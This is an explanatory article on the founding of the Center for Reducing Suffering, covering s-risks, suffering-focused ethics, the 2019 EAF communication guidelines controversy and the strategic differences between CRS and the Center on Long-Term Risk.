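# Why Tobias Baumann and Magnus Vinding founded the Center for Reducing Suffering

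## S-risks, suffering-focused ethics and the organisations that existed before 2020

Tobias Baumann and Magnus Vinding founded the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS), a small research organisation, in 2020. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, Baumann (2020) described its purpose as finding out how best to reduce severe suffering, taking all sentient beings into account. An older group in London, which took the name Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) that year, was already working towards much the same aim. It is not obvious why the founders wanted a second organisation, and no known statement by either of them describes a split.

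### S-risks

Both organisations work on s-risks (suffering risks). David Althaus and Lukas Gloor set out the idea in a 2016 essay for the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), which later became the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). They defined s-risks as events that would cause astronomical amounts of suffering, far more than Earth has seen in its history. CLR's *S-risk FAQ* (2017) repeats this definition.

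*S-risk FAQ* (Baumann, 2017) describes a scenario in which computers can run simulations so detailed that the simulated people are conscious. A very capable AI runs huge numbers of these simulations to predict what humans would do in a conflict, and the people inside them suffer. This could happen without anyone intending harm. Other s-risks don't require AI. For example, settlers could spread wildlife to other planets, and with it the suffering of wild animals. Baumann's historical precedent is factory farming, where the cheapest way people found to produce meat happened to involve immense suffering.

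Baumann argues that s-risks should be taken seriously because they could come about in many unrelated ways, and dismissing them requires great confidence that all of these are negligible. This sets a low bar for taking s-risks seriously and gives no estimate of how likely they are. When asked in 2020 for the best reason not to work on s-risks, he said they might turn out to be too improbable, or too distant for anyone to influence now, though he believed neither.

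An s-risk differs from an extinction risk. Human extinction might leave an empty universe without suffering, whereas a civilisation could survive and flourish by its own standards while its computers run "suffering subroutines", components of programs that are themselves able to suffer. Whether s-risks also count as existential risks depends on how existential risk is defined. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as a risk that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or drastically and permanently limit its potential. Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017), the text of a talk by FRI's Max Daniel, classes s-risks as a kind of existential risk, but allows for an exception if reaching humanity's full potential could itself involve astronomical suffering.

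The word "astronomical" causes more trouble. Baumann admitted in the 2020 thread that s-risks can differ in severity by many orders of magnitude, and that the definition tends to hide this because it only sets a threshold. He saw no clear solution, but thought that "reducing future suffering" or "preventing worst-case outcomes" might convey the variation better. The *S-risk FAQ* on CRS's website now opens with a revised definition that refers to suffering in "cosmically significant amounts", where significance is relative to the suffering one expects the future to contain. The comparison is now with the future instead of the past, but the definition still only sets a threshold. The older wording still appears further down the page.

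### Suffering-focused ethics

Almost any moral view counts astronomical suffering as bad, but people usually need a further reason to make preventing it a top priority. For most people in this field, that reason is suffering-focused ethics, the family of moral views that give special priority to reducing suffering. The best-known of these views is negative utilitarianism. In its pure form, it holds that only minimising suffering matters and that no amount of happiness can make up for any suffering.

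Baumann called it a misconception to equate suffering-focused ethics with this one view. Some suffering-focused views give moral weight to things other than suffering, and some hold that more than consequences matters in judging an action. A person can value happiness and still accept the procreative asymmetry, the view that there is no moral reason to create new happy beings but a strong reason not to create miserable ones. A person can also hold that happiness outweighs ordinary pains but not the most extreme ones.

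Both founders hold views towards the strong end of suffering-focused ethics. A participant in the thread brought up a Facebook poll in which both had answered that no length of extreme happiness could outweigh a day of drowning in lava. Baumann explained that the poll had asked about a trade-off in one's own life, and that he would probably have answered differently about a single minute. Vinding pointed to an online survey by the essayist Brian Tomasik in which more than 40 percent of respondents would not accept one minute of burning for any number of extra happy years. He presented it as weak evidence, since the sample was small and unrepresentative. Neither founder thinks prioritising s-risks requires such a view. Baumann thinks a finite but fairly high exchange rate between suffering and happiness can be enough.

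In the same thread, FRI co-founder Jonas Vollmer objected that some suffering-focused views imply that most happy people would be better off dead if they faced even a small chance of severe suffering later in life, which he found highly implausible. Baumann agreed that some of these views have this implication but denied that all of them do. He added that suffering-focused members of effective altruism, the movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the best ways to help others, had often promoted the variants that invite this objection.

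### The N-ratio and the E-ratio

Baumann used two ratios to separate how much the priority on s-risks depends on values from how much it depends on expectations about the future. Both come from Althaus (2018), *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*. The N-ratio is normative and measures how much weight a person gives to suffering relative to happiness. Someone with an N-ratio of 100 thinks that preventing a unit of suffering matters a hundred times as much as creating a unit of happiness. The E-ratio is empirical and measures how much happiness a person expects the future to contain for each unit of suffering.

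If the future holds *H* units of happiness and *S* units of suffering, its value is *H* − *N* × *S*. Dividing by *S* gives the value per unit of suffering, *E* − *N*, where *E* = *H*/*S*.

A future with 10 units of happiness and 1 unit of suffering has *E* = 10. It is worth 10 − 1 = +9 at an N-ratio of 1, and 10 − 100 = −90 at an N-ratio of 100. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about this future and disagree about whether it is good. They will also rank interventions differently. At an N-ratio of 1, halving the suffering adds only 0.5 to the future's value, while ensuring that the future happens adds 9. At an N-ratio of 100, halving the suffering adds 50.

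Baumann listed it as a misconception that people with suffering-focused views should welcome the end of the world, though a value of −90 may seem to imply this for someone with that N-ratio. His *S-risk FAQ* even suggests that suffering-focused altruists might help others reduce extinction risk, for the sake of moral cooperation and because they might be wrong about ethics.

The quantities in this calculation are hard to define precisely. Althaus doubts that happiness and suffering have objective units, and a person's N-ratio may depend on which experiences are compared. He imagines a woman who would accept a minute of torture only in return for many years of flourishing, but would accept a week of depression for a single good hour. For anyone who holds that no happiness can outweigh the worst suffering, the N-ratio has no finite value, so the subtraction cannot be done.

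Even so, the ratios helped Baumann answer a question in the 2020 thread about whether the disagreement between people who prioritise s-risks and people who prioritise existential risks comes from values or from facts. Baumann replied that both play a significant role, but he guessed that values are the bigger factor, because people agree somewhat more on the empirical questions. He thought that someone with his own factual beliefs and the values of William MacAskill, a philosopher and leading figure in effective altruism, would probably not make s-risks a top priority. Vollmer agreed, and put it more strongly. Most suffering-focused people he knew accepted that there is a small chance of an enormously good future, and that on many moral views this chance dominates the expected value of the future. For them, the disagreement was about how much moral weight to give that prospect.

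Baumann and Vollmer were both generalising from people they knew, and neither cited any data, although Althaus had proposed a survey of effective altruists that would have measured their N-ratios. The divide Baumann and Vollmer describe also puts CRS and CLR on the same side, so it cannot by itself explain why there are two organisations.

### From Tomasik's essays to the Center on Long-Term Risk

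The older organisation, FRI, grew out of Tomasik's website. He put a collection of essays on utilitarianism online in June 2006 and renamed it "Essays on Reducing Suffering" two years later, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*. In July 2013 he ran a Facebook poll to name a new organisation for research on future suffering, and FRI began that month. Volunteers did all the work in 2013, and FRI spent $28,422 in 2014, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page. In 2015 FRI's activities were run by two Swiss groups, the predecessors of the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), the charity that then housed FRI as its research arm.

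The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), based in Basel and later Berlin, also ran projects in global health, farm animal welfare and wild animal welfare, raised money from professional poker players and organised effective altruists in the German-speaking countries. By the end of 2018 it had narrowed its focus to what it described as its main concern, the worst s-risks from advanced AI, and was handing its community work to other groups. In 2019 it moved its headquarters to London to recruit more easily and to be near other researchers there and in Oxford. It also reported that, after feedback from others in the movement, it had turned from public moral advocacy towards research. That year it circulated guidelines on how to write about pessimistic views of the future and published a research agenda on conflict between AI systems.

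The new name followed on 6 March 2020. Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) explained that the name FRI sounded "confusing and grandiose" for such a small group, and that people easily mistook EAF for the Centre for Effective Altruism, a separate organisation in the UK. The staff left the word "suffering" out of the new name because they believed that academics associate it with direct charity or activism, but they included it in the tagline and mission statement.

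CLR legally remained a project of EAF for almost two more years. It was registered as a UK charity on 7 July 2021, according to the Charity Commission's *Governance* entry for CLR, and its operations moved to the new charity at the end of that year. EAF ceased operations in 2025.

### The founders before CRS

Baumann was writing about s-risks on his own website by 2017. His introduction from that year (Baumann, 2017) attributes the danger to a combination of powerful new technology and too little concern for the wellbeing of others. The FAQ followed in September, and two longer pieces gave the subject some structure. *A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) sorts the risks by cause. Incidental s-risks are side effects of activities that people want for other reasons, as in the simulation scenario. In agential s-risks, someone causes suffering on purpose, for instance by carrying out a threat.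 Natural s-risks arise without any agent, as wild animal suffering does.

In *Risk factors for s-risks*, Baumann (2019) then asked what would make any of these outcomes more likely or more severe. His factors include advanced technology, a lack of effort at prevention, weak security and law enforcement, and polarised values. He also considered how they might combine. This approach is useful when nobody can list all the scenarios in advance, because a society can work to reduce polarisation without knowing which catastrophe it would contribute to.

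Vinding came to the subject through ethics. He has a mathematics degree from the University of Copenhagen and had published many essays about reducing suffering on his blog, according to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Team* page. He published a book defending suffering-focused ethics in May 2020, according to the EA Forum's *Center for Reducing Suffering* page.

Any claim that Baumann split from FRI depends on whether he belonged to it. In 2020 he wrote that he had encountered the arguments for suffering-focused ethics "from the start", because he was involved with the German-speaking effective altruists around EAF and FRI. He had been more specific in September 2017, when he said that he was in close contact with FRI but that it neither employed nor paid him.

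His published work fits that description. FRI's blog carried the FAQ and, in February 2018, Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, cross-posted from his own site. He proposes that an agent adopt an additional goal that is otherwise meaningless to it, so that anyone who wants to threaten the agent targets that goal and does little damage if they carry out the threat. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* page credits the idea to unpublished work that Caspar Oesterheld did at FRI in 2016, and credits Baumann with the term and the first public post. He was evidently close to FRI's researchers.

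The 2017 statement does not cover the two years that followed. He could have taken a job at FRI in that time, but nothing suggests that he did. The Center for Reducing Suffering lists his earlier work as quantitative trading at Jane Street Capital and research on cooperative AI at University College London, with no post at FRI or EAF. He was most likely an outside collaborator. His only documented formal post at the older organisation came after he co-founded CRS. The Charity Commission's *Trustees* entry for CLR shows him on its board from 1 December 2021.

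## The founding in 2020 and how far it was a break from the Effective Altruism Foundation

Baumann presented CRS to the effective altruism community on 6 September 2020 in his question-and-answer thread, where he called CRS a "new longtermist research organisation". Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a leading moral priority. The thread seems to have been the first announcement of CRS. The EA Forum page on CRS gives only the year of its founding.

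A reader posting as MichaelA asked whether the founders had an explicit, shared theory of how their work would have an effect. Baumann replied that he and Vinding largely agreed on this and had written internal documents about it, but had not yet published anything. Their main aim was to set off a wider research effort on how best to reduce suffering, by doing research themselves and by persuading others to share their concern. MichaelA later pointed out that CLR might bring about the same result and asked how anyone would tell the two organisations' contributions apart, but Baumann did not answer that question.

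By the end of the year the founders had published a Strategic Plan, which they linked to in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *2020 End-of-Year Fundraiser* (2020). They also reported there that they had "officially set up" the organisation that year, launched its website and only recently begun to pay researchers. The nearest thing to a stated reason for the founding is their claim in the same appeal that CRS's open-ended research programme "fills an important gap". They did not say who had left the gap and mentioned neither EAF nor CLR.

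Their other statements are just as brief on this point. *About*, a short page on Vinding's website, gives only the mission of reducing severe suffering, and adds that he decided in 2026 to leave CRS for independent research. In a 2021 podcast interview with the Sentience Institute, *Tobias Baumann of the Center for Reducing Suffering on global priorities research*, Baumann said the priority was capacity building, which means investing in people and knowledge so that later efforts to reduce suffering work better. These statements explain why the founders wanted to do the work, but not why they wanted to do it outside the existing organisation. The best evidence for that is what had happened at EAF the year before.

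### What changed at EAF in 2019

EAF described the changes in *Our plans for 2020* (2019), which the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) now hosts under its own name. Until 2018, EAF wrote, people who prioritised existential risks and people who prioritised s-risks had worked together very little, although they shared many philosophical views and an interest in AI. EAF believed that its research had received less attention as a result. Against this background, EAF turned from public moral advocacy towards research and encouraged others concerned with s-risks to do the same.

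EAF's research had become more specialised. Its new agenda on conflict between AI systems covered topics such as credible commitments and peaceful bargaining, but left out several subjects that EAF considered very important, including malevolent people, the foundations of ethics, and whether to advocate rights for digital minds. EAF expected its work to cover only a small portion of the relevant issues.

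This fits the founders' remark about a gap fairly well. A year later CRS had published articles on suffering-focused ethics and was considering a project on the moral status of artificial minds, both outside EAF's agenda. The connection is an inference, since the founders never said they had EAF's agenda in mind.

### The two sets of guidelines

The change that caused open conflict was a set of rules for writing about the future, which EAF staff drafted in March 2019 and revised in September. In *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes*, Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019) worried that someone might try to cause human extinction, or interfere with efforts to prevent it, if they held three beliefs together: that the future will probably contain more bad than good, that one should act on one's own calculations even against common-sense rules and most other people's views, and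 that one should take one's ideas literally and pursue them in unconventional ways.

EAF already argued against acting alone in this way, and it did not want to stop people from taking ideas seriously, which is central to effective altruism. The remaining concern was pessimism about the future, which EAF's own writing could easily spread. Vollmer and colleagues therefore asked suffering-focused writers to promote it less. They recommended writing about practical ways to reduce s-risks without discussing how the future could be bad overall. They advised writers who wanted to discuss the underlying ethics to go beyond academic norms and include some of the best arguments against their own position, and to use graphic descriptions of suffering only where the point required them.

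The recommendations applied to personal blogs, social media, books, talks and academic publications, though writers could still share riskier texts privately among researchers. EAF did not ask anyone to lie, and wanted people to put honesty before cooperation if the two conflicted.

Some of the reasons were practical. EAF feared that other researchers would exclude a group they associated with extinction, and it expected cooperation to bring joint retreats with AI alignment researchers, advice from senior people and better access to large donors.

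In response, Nick Beckstead, then a program officer at Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in effective altruism, wrote guidelines for longtermists. *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* (Beckstead, 2019) asked them to acknowledge that the future might go badly even if humanity survives, and to avoid giving the impression that longtermism is only about extinction. It also asked them to point out assumptions that suffering-focused readers might reject, for example that it is very valuable to bring many flourishing future generations into existence, and to mention ways to prevent astronomical harms where this suited the audience. Its endorsers included Open Philanthropy, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, Bostrom and MacAskill.

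Both documents recommend discussing moral uncertainty (doubt about which ethical view is right) and put truthfulness ahead of cooperation. But EAF asked more of suffering-focused writers than Beckstead asked of longtermists. It wanted them to present the case against their own ethics, and to reconsider publishing a text if its central idea might make extinction look attractive. Beckstead asked longtermists to be open about their moral assumptions and to read some suffering-focused work, but not to present the case for suffering-focused ethics. He recommended discussing astronomical harms only to writers who felt comfortable doing so and who followed EAF's guidelines.

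### The grant and Simon Knutsson's criticism

In July 2019, the month Beckstead finished his guidelines, Open Philanthropy awarded EAF $1 million over two years, a grant that Beckstead and one other person had investigated. Open Philanthropy wrote on its grant page that it had felt "ambivalent" about EAF's work, because speculative, suffering-focused research could do harm if communicated carelessly. A major purpose of the grant was to encourage EAF and similar grantees to put more emphasis on goals that different value systems share. In its plans for 2020, EAF said it expected the guidelines to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, and gave this grant as an example.

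Both parties, then, publicly connected the money with the way EAF communicated. Neither said that the grant depended on the guidelines.

Simon Knutsson, a doctoral student in philosophy at Stockholm University who had earlier worked as a researcher at FRI, suspected that it did. In an essay first published on 16 October 2019 and later revised, Knutsson (2019) objected that a funder and its grantee had privately arranged which ideas about ethics people should promote in public. By his account, EAF required everyone it employed or funded to follow its guidelines and urged independent researchers to do the same. An EAF manager had told him, in effect, that he could probably get funding if he followed them. From another conversation, he gathered that Open Philanthropy might not have made the grant without the guidelines.

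Knutsson quoted messages from Stefan Torges, one of EAF's two executive directors. On 18 July Torges sent him both sets of guidelines and called them a "coordinated effort". Torges wrote that EAF would do less to promote pessimism about the future and s-risks, but that more widely read authors would take its perspective into account. EAF had already been able to comment on Toby Ord's forthcoming book on existential risk, and Beckstead had invited people to a research retreat that EAF held in May. On 26 July Torges asked whether Knutsson had considered changing the title or abstract of *The World Destruction Argument*, a paper that a journal had already accepted. Knutsson said no, and Torges did not pursue it. On 29 July Knutsson proposed that FRI remove him from its website. FRI did so, and his affiliation with the group ended.

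Knutsson also doubted that fear of violence was the whole explanation. Critics of classical utilitarianism, which gives happiness and suffering equal weight, have long argued that it could require killing everyone and replacing them with happier beings. He thought that if dangerous implications were a reason for restraint, they should count against the views of Beckstead and his colleagues too. He said he did not attribute malicious intent to anyone at EAF, and described Torges as someone who wanted to help those who suffer.

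The messages are good evidence that EAF tried to influence what independent researchers published. The evidence that the grant depended on the guidelines is much weaker, because it rests on Knutsson's understanding of a private conversation. In *E-mail exchange with the Open Philanthropy Project*, Knutsson (2019) reports asking whether Open Philanthropy had made the grant on condition that EAF write or distribute guidelines. A communications officer answered that Open Philanthropy had nothing to add beyond the grant page. In *Message exchange with EAF*, Knutsson (2019) reports that Torges first said he could not share further information and then said that EAF was not interested in engaging with him on the issue.

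EAF responded to the wider complaint without naming him. In its December plans, the Center on Long-Term Risk listed the handling of the guidelines among the year's mistakes. It said that it had not asked for feedback systematically enough, that some people in its network were unhappy with the outcome, and that it should have published the full text sooner.

### A proposal for two organisations

EAF also posted the plans on the Effective Altruism Forum, where one commenter called the exchange with Beckstead lopsided. The commenter argued that people with conventional values already regard astronomical suffering as terrible, so they give up little by mentioning it, whereas suffering-focused writers had to undermine their own views. The exchange might still help s-risk research attract staff and donors, the commenter said, but it would be a loss to anyone who considered it important to spread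 suffering-focused ethics. The commenter suggested that the best solution might be two organisations, with EAF working on s-risks and emphasising moral uncertainty while another group promoted suffering-focused views, and added that "there's been talk about one".

EAF disagreed about the loss, replying that nuanced and balanced arguments would persuade more effective altruists, and that its recent workshops and early drafts had drawn much more engagement than its older writing on suffering-focused ethics. It admitted that this was less clear outside effective altruism. It said that most of the people it had consulted supported the guidelines, and that it would review the guidelines at the end of 2020 and drop them if they worked badly. By the time it replied, EAF had put both documents online. After reading them, the commenter still thought that the two sides were making different kinds of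 concession, but accepted that the arrangement might be fair.

The remark in brackets is the only known sign of a second organisation before CRS appeared nine months later. It shows that people were discussing one while EAF was cutting back its moral advocacy. A separate group would also have been free to defend suffering-focused ethics without following EAF's guidelines, which gives the founders a plausible motive. But the commenter did not say who was discussing it, and neither Baumann nor Vinding is known to have objected to the guidelines.

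CRS also matches the proposal only in part. Like the commenter's second organisation, it is open about its suffering-focused perspective and publishes on the ethics, but it also studies s-risks, which the commenter would have left to EAF. Baumann did not write as if he wanted to escape the guidelines, and he gave two answers in the September thread that EAF could have published. He said that the opposition between s-risks and existential risks was perhaps a false dichotomy. Asked what success would look like, he described a society with some moral concern for all sentient beings and stable ways for people with different values to compromise.

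### Baumann's continuing work with CLR

The founding was probably not a split in the usual sense, in which members fall out with a group and leave to set up a rival, because Baumann had probably only ever been an outside collaborator. In its review of 2019, the Center on Long-Term Risk included his essay on risk factors among the year's publications but called him an "independent researcher". It also thanked him for commenting on a draft of its plans, so he knew in December 2019 where EAF was heading and was on good enough terms with its staff for them to want his opinion.

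Those relations seem to have survived the founding. When a reader of the 2020 thread asked where to donate, Baumann recommended both CLR and CRS, saying that both were doing crucial research. He added that money for s-risk work was scarce because Open Philanthropy did not focus on it. He wrote his most popular post on the forum, about reducing long-term risks from malevolent people, with David Althaus of CLR, one of the four people who wrote EAF's guidelines.

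In December 2021, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's report that month, Baumann joined a five-member board that also included Vollmer and Torges, who had co-written the guidelines.

Baumann also helps decide who receives grants from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). Its *CLR Fund* page lists the fund managers for each of 46 grants, and Baumann is among them for 29, counting two in which he took part only in later payments. Those 29 grants date from August 2021 to 30 March 2026. Brian Tomasik appears in his place on some grants from late 2021, but Baumann has been a manager on every grant since 2022. The managers decide by simple majority, and since 2023 the only managers have been Baumann, Torges and Emery Cooper.

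The fund has probably never paid for CRS's work. Neither CRS nor Vinding is among the named recipients, and of the three anonymous recipients, two received money for university courses and the third for time to consider a career. The organisations are linked through people, and this link is much better documented for Baumann than for Vinding, who has no known post at EAF or CLR and may have had different reasons for wanting a new organisation.

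Some people around EAF in 2019 have since become involved with CRS. CRS says that Tomasik, FRI's founder, is now an adviser. Knutsson works part-time on texts for its website and comments on what its staff write. In 2020 Baumann named Knutsson's writing as an influence on his views, but there is no sign that Knutsson took part in the founding.

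## The strategy: open-ended research, with AI as one risk among several

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Strategic Plan* helps explain the founders' 2020 remark about a gap. In the version on its website in September 2025, CRS wrote that research on improving the long-term future mostly concerns existential risk or AI safety, that the suffering-focused perspective "has often been neglected", and that CRS aimed to fill this gap. A footnote lists exceptions, including Tomasik's essays, Baumann's own website and some of CLR's work. The complaint was therefore about longtermist research in general, and CRS counted CLR as at least a partial exception.

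### The argument of the Strategic Plan

The plan starts from three moral commitments: to prioritize reducing suffering, especially for those who are worst off; to give suffering equal weight whoever experiences it, including wild animals and possibly invertebrates and artificial beings; and to give it equal weight whenever it occurs.

The Center for Reducing Suffering needs a factual claim as well as its commitment about time to justify working on the distant future. It claims that the future contains the vast majority of sentient beings "in expectation", meaning after weighting each possible future by its probability. If there is a 1 percent chance that the future will hold a million times as many beings as are alive now, that chance alone adds ten thousand times the present population to the expected total, even if the most likely futures hold far fewer beings.

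CRS then concentrates on the worst of these futures. In the 2020 thread, Baumann suggested that expected suffering may differ much more between the worst case and the median future than between the median and the best. But worst cases are also less likely than middling ones, so whether they matter more depends on the numbers. A 1 percent chance of a catastrophe with 10,000 units of suffering adds 100 units to the expected total, while a 50 percent chance of a future with 10 units adds 5. If the catastrophe involved just 100 units, it would add 1, and the middling future would matter more.

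Nobody has real figures for how much suffering different futures would contain. Baumann had written a document comparing a focus on worst cases with a focus on median or moderately bad futures, and said in the thread that he had reached no clear conclusion. In November 2020, on the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) blog, Vinding questioned the popular shortcut of inferring from how the severity of wars and natural disasters varies that altruists should focus on a few rare scenarios in which things go very wrong. The plan accordingly calls it only "plausible" that preventing worst-case futures is the most effective way to reduce suffering. CRS is firmer on its *About us* page, where it makes s-risks its main priority because of their scale, severity and apparent likelihood, and because few people work on them.

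CRS also argues that efforts to reduce suffering face three obstacles. Although most people agree that suffering is bad, society routinely ignores those without political power, such as animals and future generations. Anyone who tries to influence the distant future lacks reliable feedback. And people who take on such uncertain questions tend to settle on one answer too early.

CRS supports this last claim with a psychological study. The experimenters gave participants two competing hypotheses and asked them to make predictions. Participants agreed that the less plausible hypothesis deserved some weight, but tended to ignore it completely when making predictions.

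A medical example shows why this is a mistake. A doctor thinks a patient has a 70 percent chance of having disease A and a 30 percent chance of having disease B. A complication occurs in 10 percent of patients with A and 90 percent of patients with B. The right estimate is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 90 = 34 percent. A doctor who forgets about B after judging A more likely will say 10 percent.

CRS calls this the "most salient hypothesis bias" and thinks it matters especially for its own work, where countless hypotheses about what would help deserve some weight. The finding is a good reason to keep considering the less likely ones, but a weaker reason for an organisation to work on many of them at once. A researcher could give every hypothesis its proper weight and still conclude that one project has the highest expected value, or that a small group learns more by specialising.

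The plan partly addresses this worry, because CRS does not intend to do all the research itself. It wants to start a larger programme across many academic disciplines and pass the results to others, such as effective altruists and animal advocates. One idea it gives as an example of what others might adopt is reducing the risks from malevolent people, for which it shares the credit with CLR.

Alongside its research, CRS wants to build a community that will still be able to act decades from now. That means recruiting people, keeping the movement stable, maintaining good social norms and learning more before committing resources. CRS compares this to patient philanthropy, in which donors invest money now to spend later. The approach makes failure hard to notice. Baumann acknowledged in 2020 that CRS had no procedure for measuring its impact, and said it could fail if suffering-focused ideas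 never gained much traction and efforts against s-risks fizzled out. In December 2025 CRS updated a chart of its theory of change that gives a confidence level and assumptions for each step, which at least lets outsiders see where the reasoning is weakest.

### Disputes about the priority on suffering

Participants in the 2020 thread objected most to the moral starting point. Sebastian Schwiecker, who had brought up the poll about a day of drowning in lava, found the founders' answers hard to reconcile with ordinary behaviour. He wrote that people constantly accept some suffering for pleasure, such as when they drink although they expect a hangover or finish a television series when they ought to be asleep.

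Vollmer mentioned the possible reply that people make these trades to escape other discomforts, such as boredom or cravings. He did not think this reply was strong as it stood, because it offers an alternative explanation without showing that it is correct. Schwiecker answered that many people drink when they are already in a good mood.

Vinding's reply applies regardless of why people drink. A hangover is mild and the drinker agrees to it, whereas extreme suffering can be so bad that the victim finds it unbearable and can no longer consent to it. He also argued that a trade someone accepts within their own life is not necessarily acceptable when one person suffers and another benefits. Baumann made a similar distinction, and said he voted as he did because the abstract prospect of bliss did not arouse a strong desire in him.

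These replies show that hangovers are poor evidence about whether suffering in lava can be outweighed, but not that extreme suffering can never be outweighed. Anyone who holds that it can't has to say where "extreme" begins. Baumann thought that this view need not involve an abrupt break, and that someone could consistently hold that a minute in lava can be outweighed but a day cannot. The Center for Reducing Suffering's list of open research questions still includes how to answer critics who use a sequence of small steps to link mild pains to extreme ones.

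Vollmer objected that some suffering-focused views imply that most happy people would be better off dead. Another participant replied that a death causes grief and ends a person's chance to help others. Vollmer then imagined a wise and happy hermit alone on an island, whose death would affect nobody else. He still found it implausible that a small risk of severe suffering could make death the better option for the hermit.

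Vinding replied that intuitions may be unreliable here, since people are prone to optimism, evolved to prefer existence in almost any circumstances, and have little sense of how bad the worst states are. He also argued that the example doesn't favour the view that happiness and suffering count equally. If wellbeing is all that matters, that view implies that a person whose future wellbeing is slightly below zero should painlessly end their life, even if they badly want to live and finish some project. Vinding concluded that the problem comes from looking only at wellbeing, and that a suffering-focused view can avoid it by also treating premature death or frustrated preferences as serious harms. He stressed that even under pure negative utilitarianism, attempting suicide is likely to be very bad in most real cases.

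The second answer is better, but it complicates the case for treating suffering as the overriding priority. If death and frustrated preferences also matter, suffering has to be weighed against other values. Vollmer himself responded to this problem by giving more credence to other moral views.

### Can anyone influence the distant future?

Someone could share all of CRS's values and still think its work hopeless. According to Vollmer, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that s-risks seem less tractable than AI alignment, though he also expressed some enthusiasm for work on them. For someone who gives suffering great weight, the less tractable problem can still be the better choice if solving the easier one would do little to reduce suffering.

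A more serious worry is that efforts against s-risks might do harm, and that nobody can tell whether they will. Philosophers call this cluelessness. Suppose a project lowers the chance of a catastrophe by one in a million, but a side effect raises it by somewhere between half and double that amount. The net effect could be good or bad. An estimate based on the midpoint of the range would be arbitrary without evidence favoring the midpoint over any other value.

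CRS's writings mention many possible side effects of this kind. Its question list includes whether a better understanding of game theory might backfire, and how campaigns for greater moral concern could do so. In February 2021 Vinding and Baumann added that humanity might both cause s-risks and prevent ones that alien civilisations would otherwise cause. If so, it is uncertain even whether human civilisation as a whole has a positive or negative effect.

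Jesse Clifton, who wrote the Center on Long-Term Risk's (CLR's) agenda on conflict between AI systems, stepped down as its director in 2025 after this argument convinced him that people are clueless about whether work on s-risks reduces suffering overall. The researchers on CLR's conceptual team had come to a similar view, but the other staff and the board had not. One of those researchers, Anthony DiGiovanni, had earlier argued in CLR's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* that some efforts might have effects that are predictable and stable enough, for instance if researchers start from factors in the near future. Clifton's successors took the problem seriously but decided that CLR should continue its mission.

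A 2025 CRS appeal to donors lists two essays that Vinding wrote at the organization on reducing suffering "given long-term cluelessness". One proposes an approach based on virtues. Such approaches generally judge conduct by the character it expresses, so they depend less on forecasts of the far future, but they also give less help to someone choosing between two research projects. The appeal also lists an essay by the CRS researcher Teo Ajantaival on "positive common-ground proxies". A proxy here is a nearer goal that stands in for the distant one, and CRS's question list suggests better values and more cooperation between powerful agents as proxies. People can observe whether cooperation is improving, which helps with the lack of feedback, but they still have to assume that more cooperation now means less suffering later.

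### Why CLR put AI conflict first

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) focused more narrowly on AI. Its *Open Research Questions*, a list now marked as out of date, gave a priority of 10 out of 10 to comparing the suffering that controlled and uncontrolled AI would cause. Clifton's later agenda for CLR, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, set out research on how to prevent conflict between transformative AI systems, meaning systems powerful enough to change the course of civilisation. It draws on fields from international relations and game theory to machine learning. Clifton tried to choose topics that matter especially for s-risks but that researchers with other priorities would also find valuable.

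The danger comes from threats. Suppose two powerful AI systems want the same resources, and one of them has humane values. Its rival can demand a concession and threaten to create a great deal of suffering if the humane system refuses. The rival has no interest in suffering itself and would prefer its target to give in. But the target may refuse, either because it doubts the threat or because giving in would invite more demands. Neither system wants the threat carried out, but the rival now has a reason to do it, because otherwise nobody would believe its next threat.

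If the worst outcomes would arise this way, there is a good case for specialising. Few other researchers worked on the problem, the systems' designers might be able to prevent it, and the harm could be enormous. But specialising would help only if several powerful AI systems with conflicting goals come to exist and research done beforehand still applies to them.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) still focuses on AI but has changed its methods. Its research now has two streams. One is an empirical study of model personas, roughly the characters that AI models adopt. The other is conceptual work on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave no party worse off. Surrogate goals, the subject of Baumann's 2018 post, are an example of such a change.

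### What CRS meant by "agnostic"

In the Strategic Plan, CRS says it remains "agnostic" about how best to influence transformative AI, because it does not know whether, when or in what form powerful systems will emerge. It therefore wants to avoid focusing too narrowly on particular scenarios, such as a rapid takeover by a single AI system. That scenario is not central to CLR's agenda, which focuses on conflict and so involves at least two parties.

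CRS's list of research questions includes new technology as one possible area for intervention, alongside moral advocacy, malevolent people in power and better politics. CRS asks whether advanced AI will be a single agent or many systems that each perform particular tasks, whether changing technology is easier than changing society, and whether altruists should work on the technology itself or on the values and institutions that shape it. Within AI safety, CRS says it is particularly interested in work on conflict between advanced AI systems. It refers readers to CLR's agenda for details but adds its own questions, such as how to reduce the risk of catastrophic bargaining failures and how to build surrogate goals into AI systems. The two groups therefore disagreed less about whether that research was worth doing than about how much of a small field's effort should go into it.

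A broad strategy has an advantage if the future is hard to foresee. A less polarised political system, or one that keeps malevolent people out of office, would be useful whether transformative AI arrives in five years or never. But such reforms are slow, and so is capacity building. If AI systems soon begin to determine how the future goes, a movement that has been saving its resources for later may miss its best opportunity to act. The disagreement about strategy thus depends partly on how soon transformative AI is likely to arrive.

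### The turn towards AI and space in 2026

CRS took up this problem in April 2026 in *Should Suffering-Reducers Focus on AI?*, which gives the case for each side. In favour of focusing on AI, it describes how states, companies or AI systems could use the technology to make harmful values permanent. It also cites evidence from the evaluation group METR that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete has been growing exponentially. Against this focus, it questions whether current methods lead to superintelligence, and whether a small group of altruists can redirect a technology with such strong economic and strategic pressures behind it. Even success at making AI follow its designers' intentions might increase the risk of misuse.

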